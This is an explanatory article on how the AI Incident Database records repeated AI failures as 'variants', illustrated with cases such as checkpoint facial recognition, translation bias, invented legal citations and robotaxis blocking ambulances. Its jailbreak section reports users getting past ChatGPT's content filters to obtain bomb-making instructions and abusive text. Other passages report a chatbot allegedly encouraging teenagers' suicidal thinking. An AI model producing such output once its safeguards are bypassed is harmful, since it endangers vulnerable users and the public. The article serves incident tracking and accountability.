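# Incident variants: how the AI Incident Database handles repeated AI failures

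## What does the AI Incident Database record, and why were repeated failures a problem?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of cases in which an AI system reportedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. Anyone can submit a case, usually as a news article, and human editors decide whether it belongs. Entries include robotaxi crashes, wrongful arrests after a bad facial recognition match, scams with cloned voices, and legal briefs that cite nonexistent cases. In 2022 Sean McGregor, Kevin Paeth and Khoa Lam, who worked on the archive, proposed a new kind of entry, the "variant", for a further event with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as an incident already in the archive. They proposed it because one faulty AI product can harm many people in nearly the same way, and editors who describe events one at a time soon have to decide how to handle large numbers of similar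 cases.

The AI Incident Database project began in late 2018, according to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Companies that built AI had no shared record of their failures, like the systematic ones kept in aviation and nuclear power, and they kept making the same mistakes. The Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups, hosted the project at first. The database opened to the public in November 2020, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The database's *About* page names two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and credits Atherton with adding 902 incidents, more than half of the archive.

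The AI Incident Database held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports in late 2022, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports as of 13 October 2025. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, when McGregor addressed a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

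The AI Incident Database probably held a little under 1,700 incidents in late September. The newest record on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, but the true count is lower because editors retire a number when two records turn out to describe the same thing. The gap was small in the spring. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), from April, gives a count of 1,460, and the first record that the editors added in May was number 1471, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*.

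None of these totals measures how much harm AI does. Atherton, for example, describes searching Kosovo's local press and working backwards after reports of fake videos around its election. The database soon held a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, partly because he had looked there.

### Events, reports and record numbers

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version dates from 1 October, gives the current definition of an AI incident. An incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and don't rule on whether every claim is true. An event implicates AI if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the system. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause,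 or even defective. A scam with a faked video counts even though the video tool worked as its makers intended. The founders chose the word "incident" because it covers this range of events. McGregor told the May workshop that "accident" and "failure" leave out intended harms, while "vulnerability" and "hazard" don't name events.

A near harm is an event that could easily have hurt someone but didn't because of something outside the AI system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If a robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't a near harm, because the robot's built-in safeguard worked.

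The database separates events from the documents about them. It stores each document, such as a news article or a court filing, as a report. Each event gets a numbered record, called an incident ID, with a title, a date, a short neutral description and the names of those involved. Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a local newspaper covers it. An editor stores the article as a report and creates an incident ID for the obstruction. If a regulator later opens an investigation and publishes a notice, or someone files a lawsuit, those documents go under the same ID because they concern the same event. Researchers outside the AIID have adopted the same rule. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risk, counts an event or ongoing episode, together with any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident.

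Incidents have about four reports each on average. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Some incidents have far more. A page of the AI Incident Database shows 45 reports under Incident 1375, which concerns OpenAI's decision not to alert Canadian police to the ChatGPT conversations of a user whom police later suspected of a school shooting. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) treated the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest in an event. It is a poor measure of repetition because many reports can cover the same event, so the total of 6,173 reports does not distinguish widely covered events from frequent ones.

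### Risks without an event

The definition of an incident requires that something happened. By 2022, many submissions that described a danger but no event had piled up in the review queue. McGregor and colleagues gave examples in the blog post that presented the new categories. One article explained that slight changes to street signs could fool machine learning systems, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Another reported that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" that could press charges "with 97% accuracy". McGregor and colleagues thought harm from it was inevitable, but none had happened yet. A third article warned about deepfakes in online relationships without naming a case.

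Some reports in the backlog were more contentious, including at least nine about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians at checkpoints. The AIID's editors were holding these reports until they learned of a misidentification. One could argue that simply operating the system already harmed Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, or that human guards would impose much the same harm without it, in which case the reports would not meet the requirement of AI involvement.

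The 2022 paper's solution was a second tier, the AI issue, which is a harm that someone attributes to an AI system but that hasn't happened yet or that nobody has noticed. Reports like those from the checkpoints could be recorded as issues before anyone settled the argument.

McGregor and colleagues took the idea of two tiers from aviation and computer security. In aviation, an accident involves death, injury or substantial damage, and an incident is a lesser event that raised the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, unless it burns them, which makes it an accident. Operators in the United States must always report accidents but need to report incidents only if an authority asks. The computer security model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a public list that gives each known security flaw a standard number. In that system, a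 vulnerability is a weakness, such as a flaw in the software that runs a web server, and it can be fixed before it leads to an exposure, such as the release of private data from that server.

The second model fits better. Aviation's two tiers both cover events that happened and separate them by how bad the outcome was, while the AIID's tiers separate events that happened from those that might happen. The quickly extinguished cockpit fire would be in aviation's lower tier, but its AI equivalent would normally count as a near harm and so belong in the AIID's upper tier.

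The paper also argues that if countries begin to punish companies for hiding AI incidents, a tier that doesn't presume an incident took place would let a company disclose first and argue about the label afterwards, perhaps in exchange for a waiver of penalties. This is plausible for regulators, but McGregor's own later account suggests that protection from regulators isn't enough. In June 2026, he blamed product liability for companies' reluctance to share what they know, because a written record of harms may end up as evidence in a lawsuit. A regulator's waiver wouldn't stop a private plaintiff, and a document showing that a company knew of a danger before anyone got hurt could look worse in court than a report written afterwards.

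The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "hazard" for roughly what the AIID calls an "issue". In its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for example, the OECD classed an article about possible AI-assisted espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard because it described plausible future harm but no harm that had occurred. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and said they would harmonise the AIID's "issues" with it. The October 2026 guide still has "AI issue" as the category and uses "hazard" only to explain it.

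### One system, many harms

Submissions that described no event could be recorded as issues, but it was harder to handle too many events. Suppose the facial recognition system at the checkpoint does start to misidentify people, and someone reports every case. Should each case be a separate incident?

Paeth and colleagues call this problem multiplicity. An AI system that doesn't change can repeatedly harm different people in nearly the same way. For example, a translation service with a gender bias can show that bias to anyone who types the same kind of sentence. Chatbots make the problem more serious because so many people use them.

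Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and gives a harmful answer in only one of every 100,000. It would still produce 100 harmful events a day. If an editor needed 20 minutes to check each source, search for duplicates and write the record, one day's events would take about 33 hours. The AIID's two editors would each have to work nearly 17 hours a day on this one chatbot. In a year they would add 36,500 records, 25 times as many as the whole archive held in April 2026. The database actually gained 148 new incident IDs from May to July 2026, between one and two a day.

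Real editors would never hear of most of those hundred answers. The AIID depends mainly on public sources, and a person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot rarely ends up in the news, so repeated failures don't necessarily lead to many submissions. Still, in December 2022, as generative models were reaching the public, McGregor and colleagues predicted that the database's growth curve would "soon become vertical". The rate has risen from around 20 new incidents a month in 2022 to 49 a month in the middle of 2026, which is far from vertical. These figures may understate the change, since the archive cannot grow faster than its editors can work. McGregor was still worried in May 2026, when one of his slides, on the deliberate misuse of AI, read "We are approaching an infinity".

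With limited hours, editors can record a few events in enough detail for someone else to work out what went wrong with the system and under what circumstances, but then nobody can tell from the archive whether the failure happened once or ten thousand times. Recording every event would leave little time for each. At one minute per event (another invented figure), the chatbot's hundred daily events would take an hour and 40 minutes, but an editor can record little more than a date and a link in a minute, and an engineer would learn almost nothing about the cause from a hundred such entries. Each new record also creates more work, because other people then investigate and classify it.

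The OECD's monitor tends towards breadth, using machines to process and group news articles. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's number of incidents. But because it starts from news coverage, it would also miss most of the chatbot's hundred daily answers.

The variant was meant to let editors write up the first event in full, then attach nearly identical events to it with much less work.

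The AIID's taxonomies serve a different purpose. In the database, a taxonomy is a set of labels that an outside group designs and applies to incidents. The *List of taxonomies* has three in use. The first, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, labels the harm, for instance by the sector where it occurred. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers causes: what the system was for, what technology it used and how that technology failed. The third, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts incidents by type of risk, whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intended and whether it came before or after deployment.

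In 2024, the archive had over 750 incidents, but only 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. An automated tool has since applied the MIT scheme to every incident in the October 2025 collection, which shows that labelling, at least, can keep up with the number of incidents.

But labels don't solve multiplicity, because someone still has to create a record for each event before it can be labeled. Labels also group incidents by resemblance, not by the system involved. If two companies' chatbots each give a user dangerous medical advice, the two incidents may have identical labels for harm, cause and risk, but neither is a variant of the other because they involve different systems. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of the AIID's incidents one at a time in 13 categories of harm, and its makers acknowledge that this misses diffuse harms that build up across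 many events.

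## What makes an event a variant of a known incident?

In November 2022, McGregor and colleagues defined a variant as an incident that has "the same causative factors", "similar harms" and "the same intelligent systems" as a known incident. An event must meet all three conditions and be an incident itself, so a danger that hasn't yet hurt or nearly hurt anyone can't be a variant.

### System, cause and harm

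A variant must involve the same system as the original incident, so a similar failure in a rival product doesn't count. Suppose two police forces buy face-matching software from different companies. Both companies trained their software on too few photographs of Black people, and each program leads to the wrongful arrest of a Black man. The cause and the harm match, but the second arrest isn't a variant of the first. Separating them makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a particular product keeps failing, because one company could fix its software while the other's kept producing false matches.

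It is less clear what counts as the same system. McGregor and colleagues left "intelligent system" undefined in 2022. In the October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include the data, operators and workflows around a model. Under that definition, two police forces running identical software could have different systems if, for instance, only one has a trained examiner check every match. Products also change while keeping their names. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026, but they give editors no rule for when an update creates a new system. An editor who went by brand name would group ChatGPT's failures from 2022 and 2026 together, although OpenAI has replaced the model behind it several times.

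Car crashes can differ only in their cause. Paeth and colleagues mention several entries about the same vehicle models and systems, with causes as different as sudden braking on a highway and a misread stop sign. One record they cite concerns a Tesla that allegedly braked without warning in a tunnel and set off a pile-up. Another concerns Tesla's Autopilot software mistaking the Moon for a yellow traffic light. Suppose two cars with the same software were hit from behind, one after braking without warning and the other after slowing for the Moon. The system would be the same and the harm similar, but neither crash would be a variant of the other because the software would have failed in different ways.

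That conclusion depends on how finely one describes a cause. The two crashes share a cause if it is described as "braked when nothing was in the way." The definition doesn't set a level of detail, and news reports often contain too little information to choose one. Paeth and colleagues point out that crash reports frequently lack any technical detail that would distinguish one event from another, and that some investigations group crashes together. For example, the US road safety regulator opened a single new probe into Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Newspapers usually report which car was involved and who got hurt, but the reason it braked may be in logs that only the manufacturer has. Cause is therefore probably the hardest of the three conditions to check.

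An event can also meet every condition except the one about harm. For example, the software at a security gate might match a face to the wrong person twice. The first time, guards detain an innocent traveller. The second time, they let an armed man through because the software matched him to a permit holder. The system and the technical failure are the same, but the harms have little in common.

Variants are harder to identify when the same failure causes harms of different severity. A robotaxi that fails to notice low objects might dent a parked trailer one week and injure a small child the next. McGregor and colleagues required "similar" harms but didn't explain whether the harms must be similar in kind, in seriousness or both.

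### The checkpoint example

McGregor and colleagues illustrated the idea with the Israeli checkpoints that use facial recognition on Palestinians. At one of these checkpoints, according to a 2019 report by the US broadcaster NPR, a person puts an electronic identity card on a sensor and looks into a small camera, and panels open to let them through.

The reports in the AIID's queue would start as issues because nobody yet knew of a misidentification. McGregor and colleagues doubted that the surveillance alone counted as an incident, since soldiers might cause much the same harm without the cameras.

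The first known misidentification would turn the reports into an incident and make the causal question easier to answer. Soldiers might stop and search people with or without the software, but a person detained because the software matched his face to somebody else's probably wouldn't have been detained in the same way without it. Editors would create an incident ID for this event and attach the accumulated reports to it.

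Every later misidentification by the same system would then be a variant. McGregor and colleagues explained that it would share the "system, goals, technical failings, harms, and harmed population" of the first. This list is more specific than their definition, which leaves out the harmed population. It also suggests that "causative factors" covers both what the operators wanted the system to do and what went wrong technically. If the same system misidentified a foreign aid worker, the event would meet the three formal conditions but the harmed population would be different, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it would still count as a variant.

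In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 368* concerns Blue Wolf, a phone app with which Israeli soldiers monitored Palestinians in the West Bank. Its ten reports include the NPR article about checkpoints and are probably much the same ones that had been waiting in the queue. Khoa Lam, who wrote the variant paper with two co-authors, edited the entry. The description concerns surveillance and doesn't mention misidentification, so the database ended up treating the monitoring as the harm, which was the option the paper had described as doubtful.

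The AI Incident Database's *Incident 659* covers a programme that Israeli military intelligence reportedly ran in Gaza after the attacks of 7 October 2023, using technology from the company Corsight together with Google Photos. According to the record, the programme allegedly misidentified people, including the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained on 19 November 2023. Under the scheme in the paper, the first misidentification would have been the incident and the others its variants. The database instead has one record, with three reports, for the whole programme and all its alleged errors.

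Editors linked the Gaza and West Bank records as "similar incidents". They couldn't easily have made one a variant of the other, because the West Bank record names a different developer, AnyVision, and describes monitoring, whereas the Gaza record also includes wrongful identification.

Practice differed from the hypothetical partly because of how the information was obtained. The paper assumed that someone would report every misidentification separately. In practice, journalists learned about a secret programme from intelligence officers, who could describe errors in general terms but apparently gave a name and date for few of them. Editors can't create a variant for an event they can't tell apart from the others.

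### Less work, and data for safety tests

In the paper, McGregor and colleagues introduced variants to save labour on repeated events. In the December 2022 blog post, they added that variants could also build up large datasets of inputs that had led to harm. They hoped these datasets would come to define safety testing across the industry and let companies measure a product's safety instead of only describing it, as they had before.

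Such a test would be simple in principle. Suppose the database has collected 500 prompts that made a chatbot give dangerous medical advice. The chatbot's developer could run all 500 on the next version before releasing it. If 40 still produced dangerous answers, engineers would know that the fault persisted and which kinds of wording set it off. A single incident would supply only one of those prompts, however thoroughly an editor described it.

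The two aims can conflict, because an editor trying to save labour would record as little as possible about each repeat, while a tester needs the exact input, the output and preferably the version of the system. This isn't much of a problem with a chatbot, since a user can quickly paste the prompt and answer into a form. At a checkpoint, though, the input is a camera image in a military database, and neither the person misidentified nor a journalist is likely to obtain it. Such a variant would help with counting but be almost useless as test data.

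This may be why the blog post announced that the AIID would begin with "bad generative text" and move on to other types of system later. The paper had already extended variants to text generators such as GPT-3 and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to McGregor and colleagues, models like these produce thousands of incidents that nobody reports. Many have the same cause and similar harms, so editors could collect them under the first such incident, where they would inform any later investigation.

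Few of the harmful outputs from generators make the news, so making repeated events easier to process wouldn't have helped much with them. The database also had to accept cases from the people who saw them, without waiting for a published article. The paper is dated 18 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 12 days later.

### A number for every variant

Grouping events under one incident makes it harder to cite any one of them. Each AIID incident has a permanent page that people can cite by number, but if an incident has ten variants, that number alone doesn't identify a single event. The 2022 paper therefore proposed a longer identifier, in the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#.

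The AI Incident Database's *Incident 420* concerns users who got around ChatGPT's content filters soon after its release. If the database had recorded variants of it, the second might have been numbered AIID:420.2. In this invented example, "AIID" identifies the organisation that assigned the number, "420" the original incident and "2" the variant. Older citations would still work, because "420" alone would refer to the incident as first reported.

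In 2022, "AIID" was the only namespace, but McGregor and colleagues expected other databases to add their own, perhaps using country codes. If France and Japan each set up a national database, both would soon have an incident number 420, and the prefix would distinguish them. The prefix wouldn't show when two databases had recorded the same event, however. A crash in both the AIID and a national archive would have two valid identifiers, and somebody would still have to notice the match.

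There is no sign that the scheme came into use. The blog post called it a "planned" identifier. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2022 paper, cited incidents by number alone. The page for Incident 420 shows only "420", and the October 2026 guide doesn't mention the longer format.

In December 2022, the AIID's developers were also adapting its software so that countries, regulators and companies could exchange records, but in June 2026 McGregor wrote that this network had "not materialized in the way we hoped". He blamed politics as well as companies' fear of lawsuits. Governments have long coordinated data about security flaws, which most people regard as useful to everyone, but collecting data that could make powerful companies liable for harm is politically much harder. The European Union and California require companies to report some AI incidents, though only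 the most serious or safety-critical ones, and McGregor noted that no infrastructure yet exists to analyse and distribute such reports at scale.

The prefix served little purpose because no other databases used the scheme. The variant number would have been useful even within a single archive, because it would have let researchers refer to a particular repeat.

### How the definition changed

Versions of the definition appear in the paper, in a note on every incident page, and in the 2026 guide. The note originally repeated the paper's definition word for word, as a test copy of the page for *Incident 368* shows, but the AIID later shortened it.

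| Version | System | Causes | Harms | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper by McGregor and colleagues | Same | Same | Similar | None |
| Current note on the AI Incident Database's incident pages | Same | Same | Same | Goes under the first reported incident and needs no outside report |
| 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor | Same | Substantially similar | Substantially similar | Must be a "distinct incident" |

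Read literally, the current note is stricter about harm than the paper, because it requires the same harms instead of similar ones. This probably comes from shortening, as the note also describes a variant as "similar to a known case". The note's rule about evidence matters more. Unlike an ordinary incident, a variant doesn't need a report from outside the database, so a user can submit a chatbot's harmful answer directly. This lets the database record events that no journalist covers, but an editor may have only the submitter's word that the exchange took place.

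The note puts variants under the first incident reported to the database, which may not be the first to happen, the worst or the most typical. If a newspaper covered a chatbot failure in March and a user later submitted an almost identical one from January, the January event would be the variant.

The guide relaxes the condition on causes from "same" to "substantially similar". This is realistic, because outsiders can rarely establish that two failures had exactly the same cause, but it gives editors more room to disagree. The guide tightens the condition on harms, from "similar" to "substantially similar". The dented trailer and the injured child might pass as similar harms, since both came from a collision, but they are hardly substantially similar.

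It would be a mistake to read too much into the word "substantially", though, because Atherton and McGregor seem to have thought they were restating the old rule. When they explain how to apply the conditions, they leave the word out, ask for "similar" causes and harms, and call the criteria "inherited". The 2022 paper wasn't consistent either. Its formal definition requires the same factors, but its passage on text and image generators refers to incidents with "similar factors".

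The word "distinct" makes explicit that a variant is a new event, not another report on the old one. But calling a variant a distinct *incident* is hard to reconcile with the note's exemption for variants from the rule about evidence. Atherton and McGregor require at least one source that supports the essential facts of an incident, and they neither repeat nor withdraw that exemption. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence, so a user who posts a screenshot publicly may have a source, while one who submits it only to the AIID has to rely on the exemption.

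## How should a repeated jailbreak, biased output or crash be filed?

An editor who receives a new article about an AI failure has to work out whether it concerns an event already in the database, a repeat of one, or something new. In the October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor put the decisions in this order:

1. Search for an existing record, using incident summaries, the pages for the companies and systems involved, and likely synonyms.
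2. If the source mainly adds information about an event already on file, attach it to that incident as another report.
3. If it describes a different event with the same system, substantially similar causes and similar harm, consider making it a variant.
4. If the event differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm, create a new incident. Link it to the earlier one as a related incident if that would be useful.
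5. If there is no qualifying event, file the source as an issue or leave it out.

A paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to an attack nobody has yet used would be filed as an issue. The database usually excludes a source altogether if AI didn't help cause the harm, or if nobody suffered more than ordinary inconvenience. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline don't count as an incident, because Atherton and McGregor don't accept scale as a substitute for harm. Repeating a harmless error presumably doesn't make it an incident either.

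The steps for variants and new incidents overlap. Two events can share a system, a cause and a type of harm but involve different people in different cities, and "actors" and "setting" are both grounds for a new incident. Atherton and McGregor add two qualifications that mostly favour separate records. If the system behind either event is unknown, or the mechanism differs substantially, linking the events as related incidents is usually safer than filing one as a variant. Editors may also open a new incident for a true repeat if grouping would hide distinct actors, places, official responses or historical significance.

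The second qualification probably explains why the AI Incident Database files two teenagers' suicides as separate incidents. Its *ChatGPT users* page lists Incident 1192, which concerns a 16-year-old, and Incident 1783, which concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Both boys' parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their sons' suicidal thinking, and the database lists GPT-4o as the model in both cases. The two incidents nearly meet all the conditions for a variant, but few people would want to file one boy's death as a variant of the other's.

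A related-incident link is looser and can be based on a shared actor, mechanism, campaign, lawsuit or official response. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating it as proof that two events had the same cause.

### Campaigns and the events within them

Influence operations are hard to divide into separate events. Paeth and colleagues mention one record about a long-running operation in which Kremlin-linked groups allegedly used generative AI to spread disinformation across Latin America. They mention another about a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, which was part of a Russian campaign but had enough reporting for its own record.

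Under the 2026 guide, editors can file a campaign as one incident if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and aim. They can also give an event within the campaign its own record if someone has documented it independently and researchers would want to find it separately, perhaps because it had a particular victim or consequence. The same article can support both records, which editors then link as related incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every post, image or target.

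It seems to follow that a fake video from a campaign usually isn't a variant, even if the same people made 50 others with the same tool, because the campaign's record already covers it. If the video deserves its own record, the guide calls for a related-incident link.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Incident 420 in the AI Incident Database, *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*, contains 11 reports about jailbreaks of ChatGPT. In one, a LessWrong forum user described testing ways around the safety features. The London *Times* wrote that developers had obtained bomb-making instructions, several outlets covered racist answers, and *Vice* reported that the chatbot had written about child sexual abuse.

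These reports describe many separate exchanges, which used different methods and could have caused very different harms. Strictly, reports under one incident ID should concern one event or traceable episode. The editors seem to have treated the weakness of ChatGPT's filters in its first months as a single episode.

In the current guide, Atherton and McGregor treat a security weakness as an issue unless an attacker exploits it or puts a real target in danger, and they say a chatbot's answer isn't an incident just because it is false or offensive. They don't discuss Incident 420, but most of its reports seem to describe people testing the chatbot to see what it would produce, which suggests that those reports would now be filed as issues.

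The developers in the *Times* story demonstrated the danger of AI-generated bomb-making instructions. Incident 1743, by contrast, concerns a suspect in the fatal Red Fort bombing in Delhi, who allegedly received bomb-making guidance from ChatGPT and used AI-generated answers while experimenting with devices. The summary doesn't mention a jailbreak, but an event like this would qualify as an incident with or without one, because a fatal bombing allegedly followed the guidance.

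The site still listed Incident 420 as an incident in November 2026. Atherton and McGregor apply the guide to new records and records that editors are actively revising, and they want any wider clean-up of old entries to be a planned project. The archive will therefore contain jailbreak incidents from 2022 that an editor would probably file as issues today, which could mislead anyone comparing 2022 with 2026.

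A jailbreak that causes harm can spread between users and products. For example, a fraudster might use one to get scam messages from a chatbot, then use the messages to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. A month later, another fraudster might use the same jailbreak on the same chatbot to cheat somebody else. The guide has no such example, but the second fraud appears to meet the conditions for a variant. If the second fraudster used a rival company's chatbot instead, the fraud would be a new incident because the system would be different, and the shared mechanism would justify a related-incident link.

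If a researcher only showed that the jailbreak worked on both chatbots, one issue could probably cover both, since the guide gives a vulnerability in a whole class of models as an example of an issue. The database has also grouped several companies' products in one incident, such as Incident 1188, which covers models from Google, xAI and DeepSeek that reportedly gave answers in line with Chinese censorship. So if one fraudster had used both chatbots in a single operation, one incident would probably be enough.

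### Gendered translations

Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for he, she and it, so a program translating into English often has to pick one. The AI Incident Database lists Google Translate's handling of this as Incident 59. According to the incident's description, which credits a 2016 study, the service used "he" for doctors, engineers and soldiers, and "she" for nurses, teachers and shop assistants.

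The incident has ten reports, including academic research, newspaper coverage and an article about Google's decision to show both feminine and masculine translations. Annotators for the AI Incident Database found no tangible harm but recorded an intangible one.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an issue if the source doesn't identify any events behind it. By default, they also exclude model errors that never leave testing. Incident 59 would probably be an issue under these rules, because the main evidence comes from researchers who entered sentences and examined the translations. Millions of people may have received the same translations, but the record doesn't identify anyone who suffered a particular consequence.

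An incident would need something more specific. For example, a woman might apply for an engineering job with a reference letter in Turkish and be rejected because the translation calls the engineer "he" and seems to describe someone else. If another employer rejected a second woman for the same reason, her case could be a variant of the first, provided Google hadn't changed the system in between. This is an inference from the general rules, since the guide doesn't discuss translation.

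Statistics can still be evidence of an incident. Atherton and McGregor accept a case in which a system makes a consequential decision about an identifiable group, such as women applying for jobs. If a company's hiring software wrongly rejected 300 women, a table of rejection rates might be the best evidence, but it would reflect real decisions about those women. An editor would probably record the whole deployment as one incident rather than as one incident and 299 variants.

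The database used to record diffuse harms as incidents more readily. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that it indexed harms to society even when nobody could observe them in any one person. Their example was YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more election fraud content to users who already doubted the election. The 2026 guide also covers ongoing harms, but its criteria include a bounded deployment and traceable decisions.

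One of the reports under Incident 59 also illustrates the condition about causes. In *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, Kayser-Bril translated 11 occupations between languages that mark gender. Google Translate turned a German phrase for four male and female historians into a Spanish phrase that, as Kayser-Bril read it, meant four male ones. The software lost the gender specified in the German phrase, whereas it had to supply a gender for the Turkish sentences, which contained none. Google blamed English, presumably because the service translated through it. If both failures had caused real harm, they would be related incidents rather than variants because their mechanisms differ enough.

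### Invented legal citations

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers sometimes cite them without checking. Atherton and McGregor count this as an incident once an invented case reaches a consequential stage, such as a filing in court. If a colleague catches the case in a private draft, it is normally a product error or an issue.

The AI Incident Database uses a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell as a model for writing titles. According to the OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), the firm apologised to a federal judge after an opposing firm found numerous fabricated citations. Such cases cause similar harm because the court and the other side waste time on law that doesn't exist. But a second filing can be a variant only if the same system produced it, and lawyers often don't name the tool they used.

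In the AI Incident Database's *California Immigration Attorneys Reportedly Sanctioned Over Briefs Containing Probable Hallucinations* (2026), for example, a federal appeals court found only that unlicensed brief writers had "probably" used generative AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, lists a Wisconsin lawyer who admitted using a "new legal research medium". Editors aren't allowed to assume that a lawyer used ChatGPT because it is popular, so cases like these can't pass the test for a variant. Under the guide, editors should file each one as a separate incident and link it to others where that is useful.

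In a California insurance case that Charlotin lists, lawyers used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini to prepare one outline, and colleagues copied its invented citations into a brief. Even an outsider who knows which tools were used might never learn which one produced which fake citation. The lawyers then filed a revised brief that still contained six AI-generated errors. An editor would probably treat both briefs as one incident, since the second was a failed attempt to correct the first.

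The database has also grouped filings by lawsuit instead of by tool. In the AI Incident Database's *Four Lawyers Reportedly Sanctioned After Purportedly AI-Related Hallucinated Citations Appeared* (2026), both sides of a Mississippi case submitted invented citations. One lawyer used a product called First Drafts, and an opponent used a different research tool. The filings couldn't be variants of each other, but they share an incident ID, apparently because one judge dealt with them in one order.

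The best candidate for a variant would be a second court filing whose lawyer admits to using the same version of ChatGPT as the first, in a different court and for an unrelated client. Even then, an editor could open a new incident because the lawyers, courts and penalties differ. Almost every pair of filings differs in these ways, so opening a new incident could easily become the normal practice instead of the exception.

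An editor might also consider Incident 464, in which ChatGPT gave users nonexistent references. A later court filing could involve the same system and failure, but misleading a judge is quite a different harm from giving a user a useless reference, so a related-incident link again seems the better choice.

The pages also show "Similar Incidents" that software selects by comparing text, but these are a poor way to find repeats. The suggestions for the Mississippi case are about defamation through autocomplete, disputed ratings of New York teachers, and software for assessing criminal defendants, and none involves an invented citation.

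### Robotaxis that block emergency crews

The guide's robotaxi example covers only the regulator's notice. The notice goes under the original incident, like any later document about the same event. It can be filed as another report or as a response (an action someone took because of the incident).

The editors handled a real obstruction in much the same way. *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, describes a Waymo car that stopped across a street on 1 March and briefly blocked an ambulance. The car moved after a police officer contacted the company through its speaker system. The local ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patients. The editors filed three later articles under the same incident, covering a council member's complaint, a city hearing and Waymo's refusal to attend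 a safety meeting.

Officials said at the hearing that as many as five Waymos had blocked emergency crews responding to the shooting. One could describe this as one incident with four variants. The editors kept a single record, which seems sensible for one emergency on one night, but anyone counting incident IDs would see one obstruction instead of five.

A Waymo also got in the way of emergency crews in Dallas after a gas explosion that killed three people. According to Firehouse's *Waymo Car Blocks Dallas First Responders from Getting to Explosion*, a deputy constable found the empty car partly blocking the fire engines' route. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) puts the delay at more than three minutes and attributes part of it to a remote dispatcher, who asked for the officer's identification before acting.

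The guide has no example of a second obstruction, so an editor has to infer how to file one. The Dallas obstruction is clearly a new event, not another report on Austin. Both involve the same company and the same basic problem of a car that doesn't clear the way. But the causes may differ, because the dispatcher's request seems to have prolonged the delay in Dallas. Atherton and McGregor include human operators in their definition of an AI system, so an editor can't treat the dispatcher as outside it. The harm may also be more serious in one case than the other, since a three-minute delay at a fatal fire could matter much more than a brief one that didn't affect patients.

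Filing a new incident with a link to the Austin one therefore seems safest. A variant would be easier to defend if Waymo's logs showed that both cars had misinterpreted the emergency in the same way. A variant would be impossible if the second car were another company's. For example, *Cruise Robotaxi Initially Blamed for Ambulance Delay* concerns a similar obstruction in San Francisco in 2023, but Cruise built its own driving system.

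When a source describes many repeats together, editors have sometimes avoided the choice by recording them as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo* page has a single entry for 13 robotaxis that drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California between 11 April and 18 May 2026. Another entry covers at least 19 times that Waymos passed stopped school buses. Under the guide, an event can be "a traceable series of occurrences" as well as a campaign, so these repeats can qualify even though nobody was pursuing an aim through them.

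This saves work, but it makes the filing depend on how the press reports the events. If reporters had covered the 13 construction-zone entries separately, the database might have recorded 13 incidents, or one incident and 12 variants.

### Where does a variant go on the form?

An editor who decides that a failure is a variant may have trouble entering it. The guide's table of fields for submitting a full report lists only two options for "Report Type", incident and issue. In another field, submitters enter an existing incident's ID if the source concerns the same event, or leave the field blank for a new incident.

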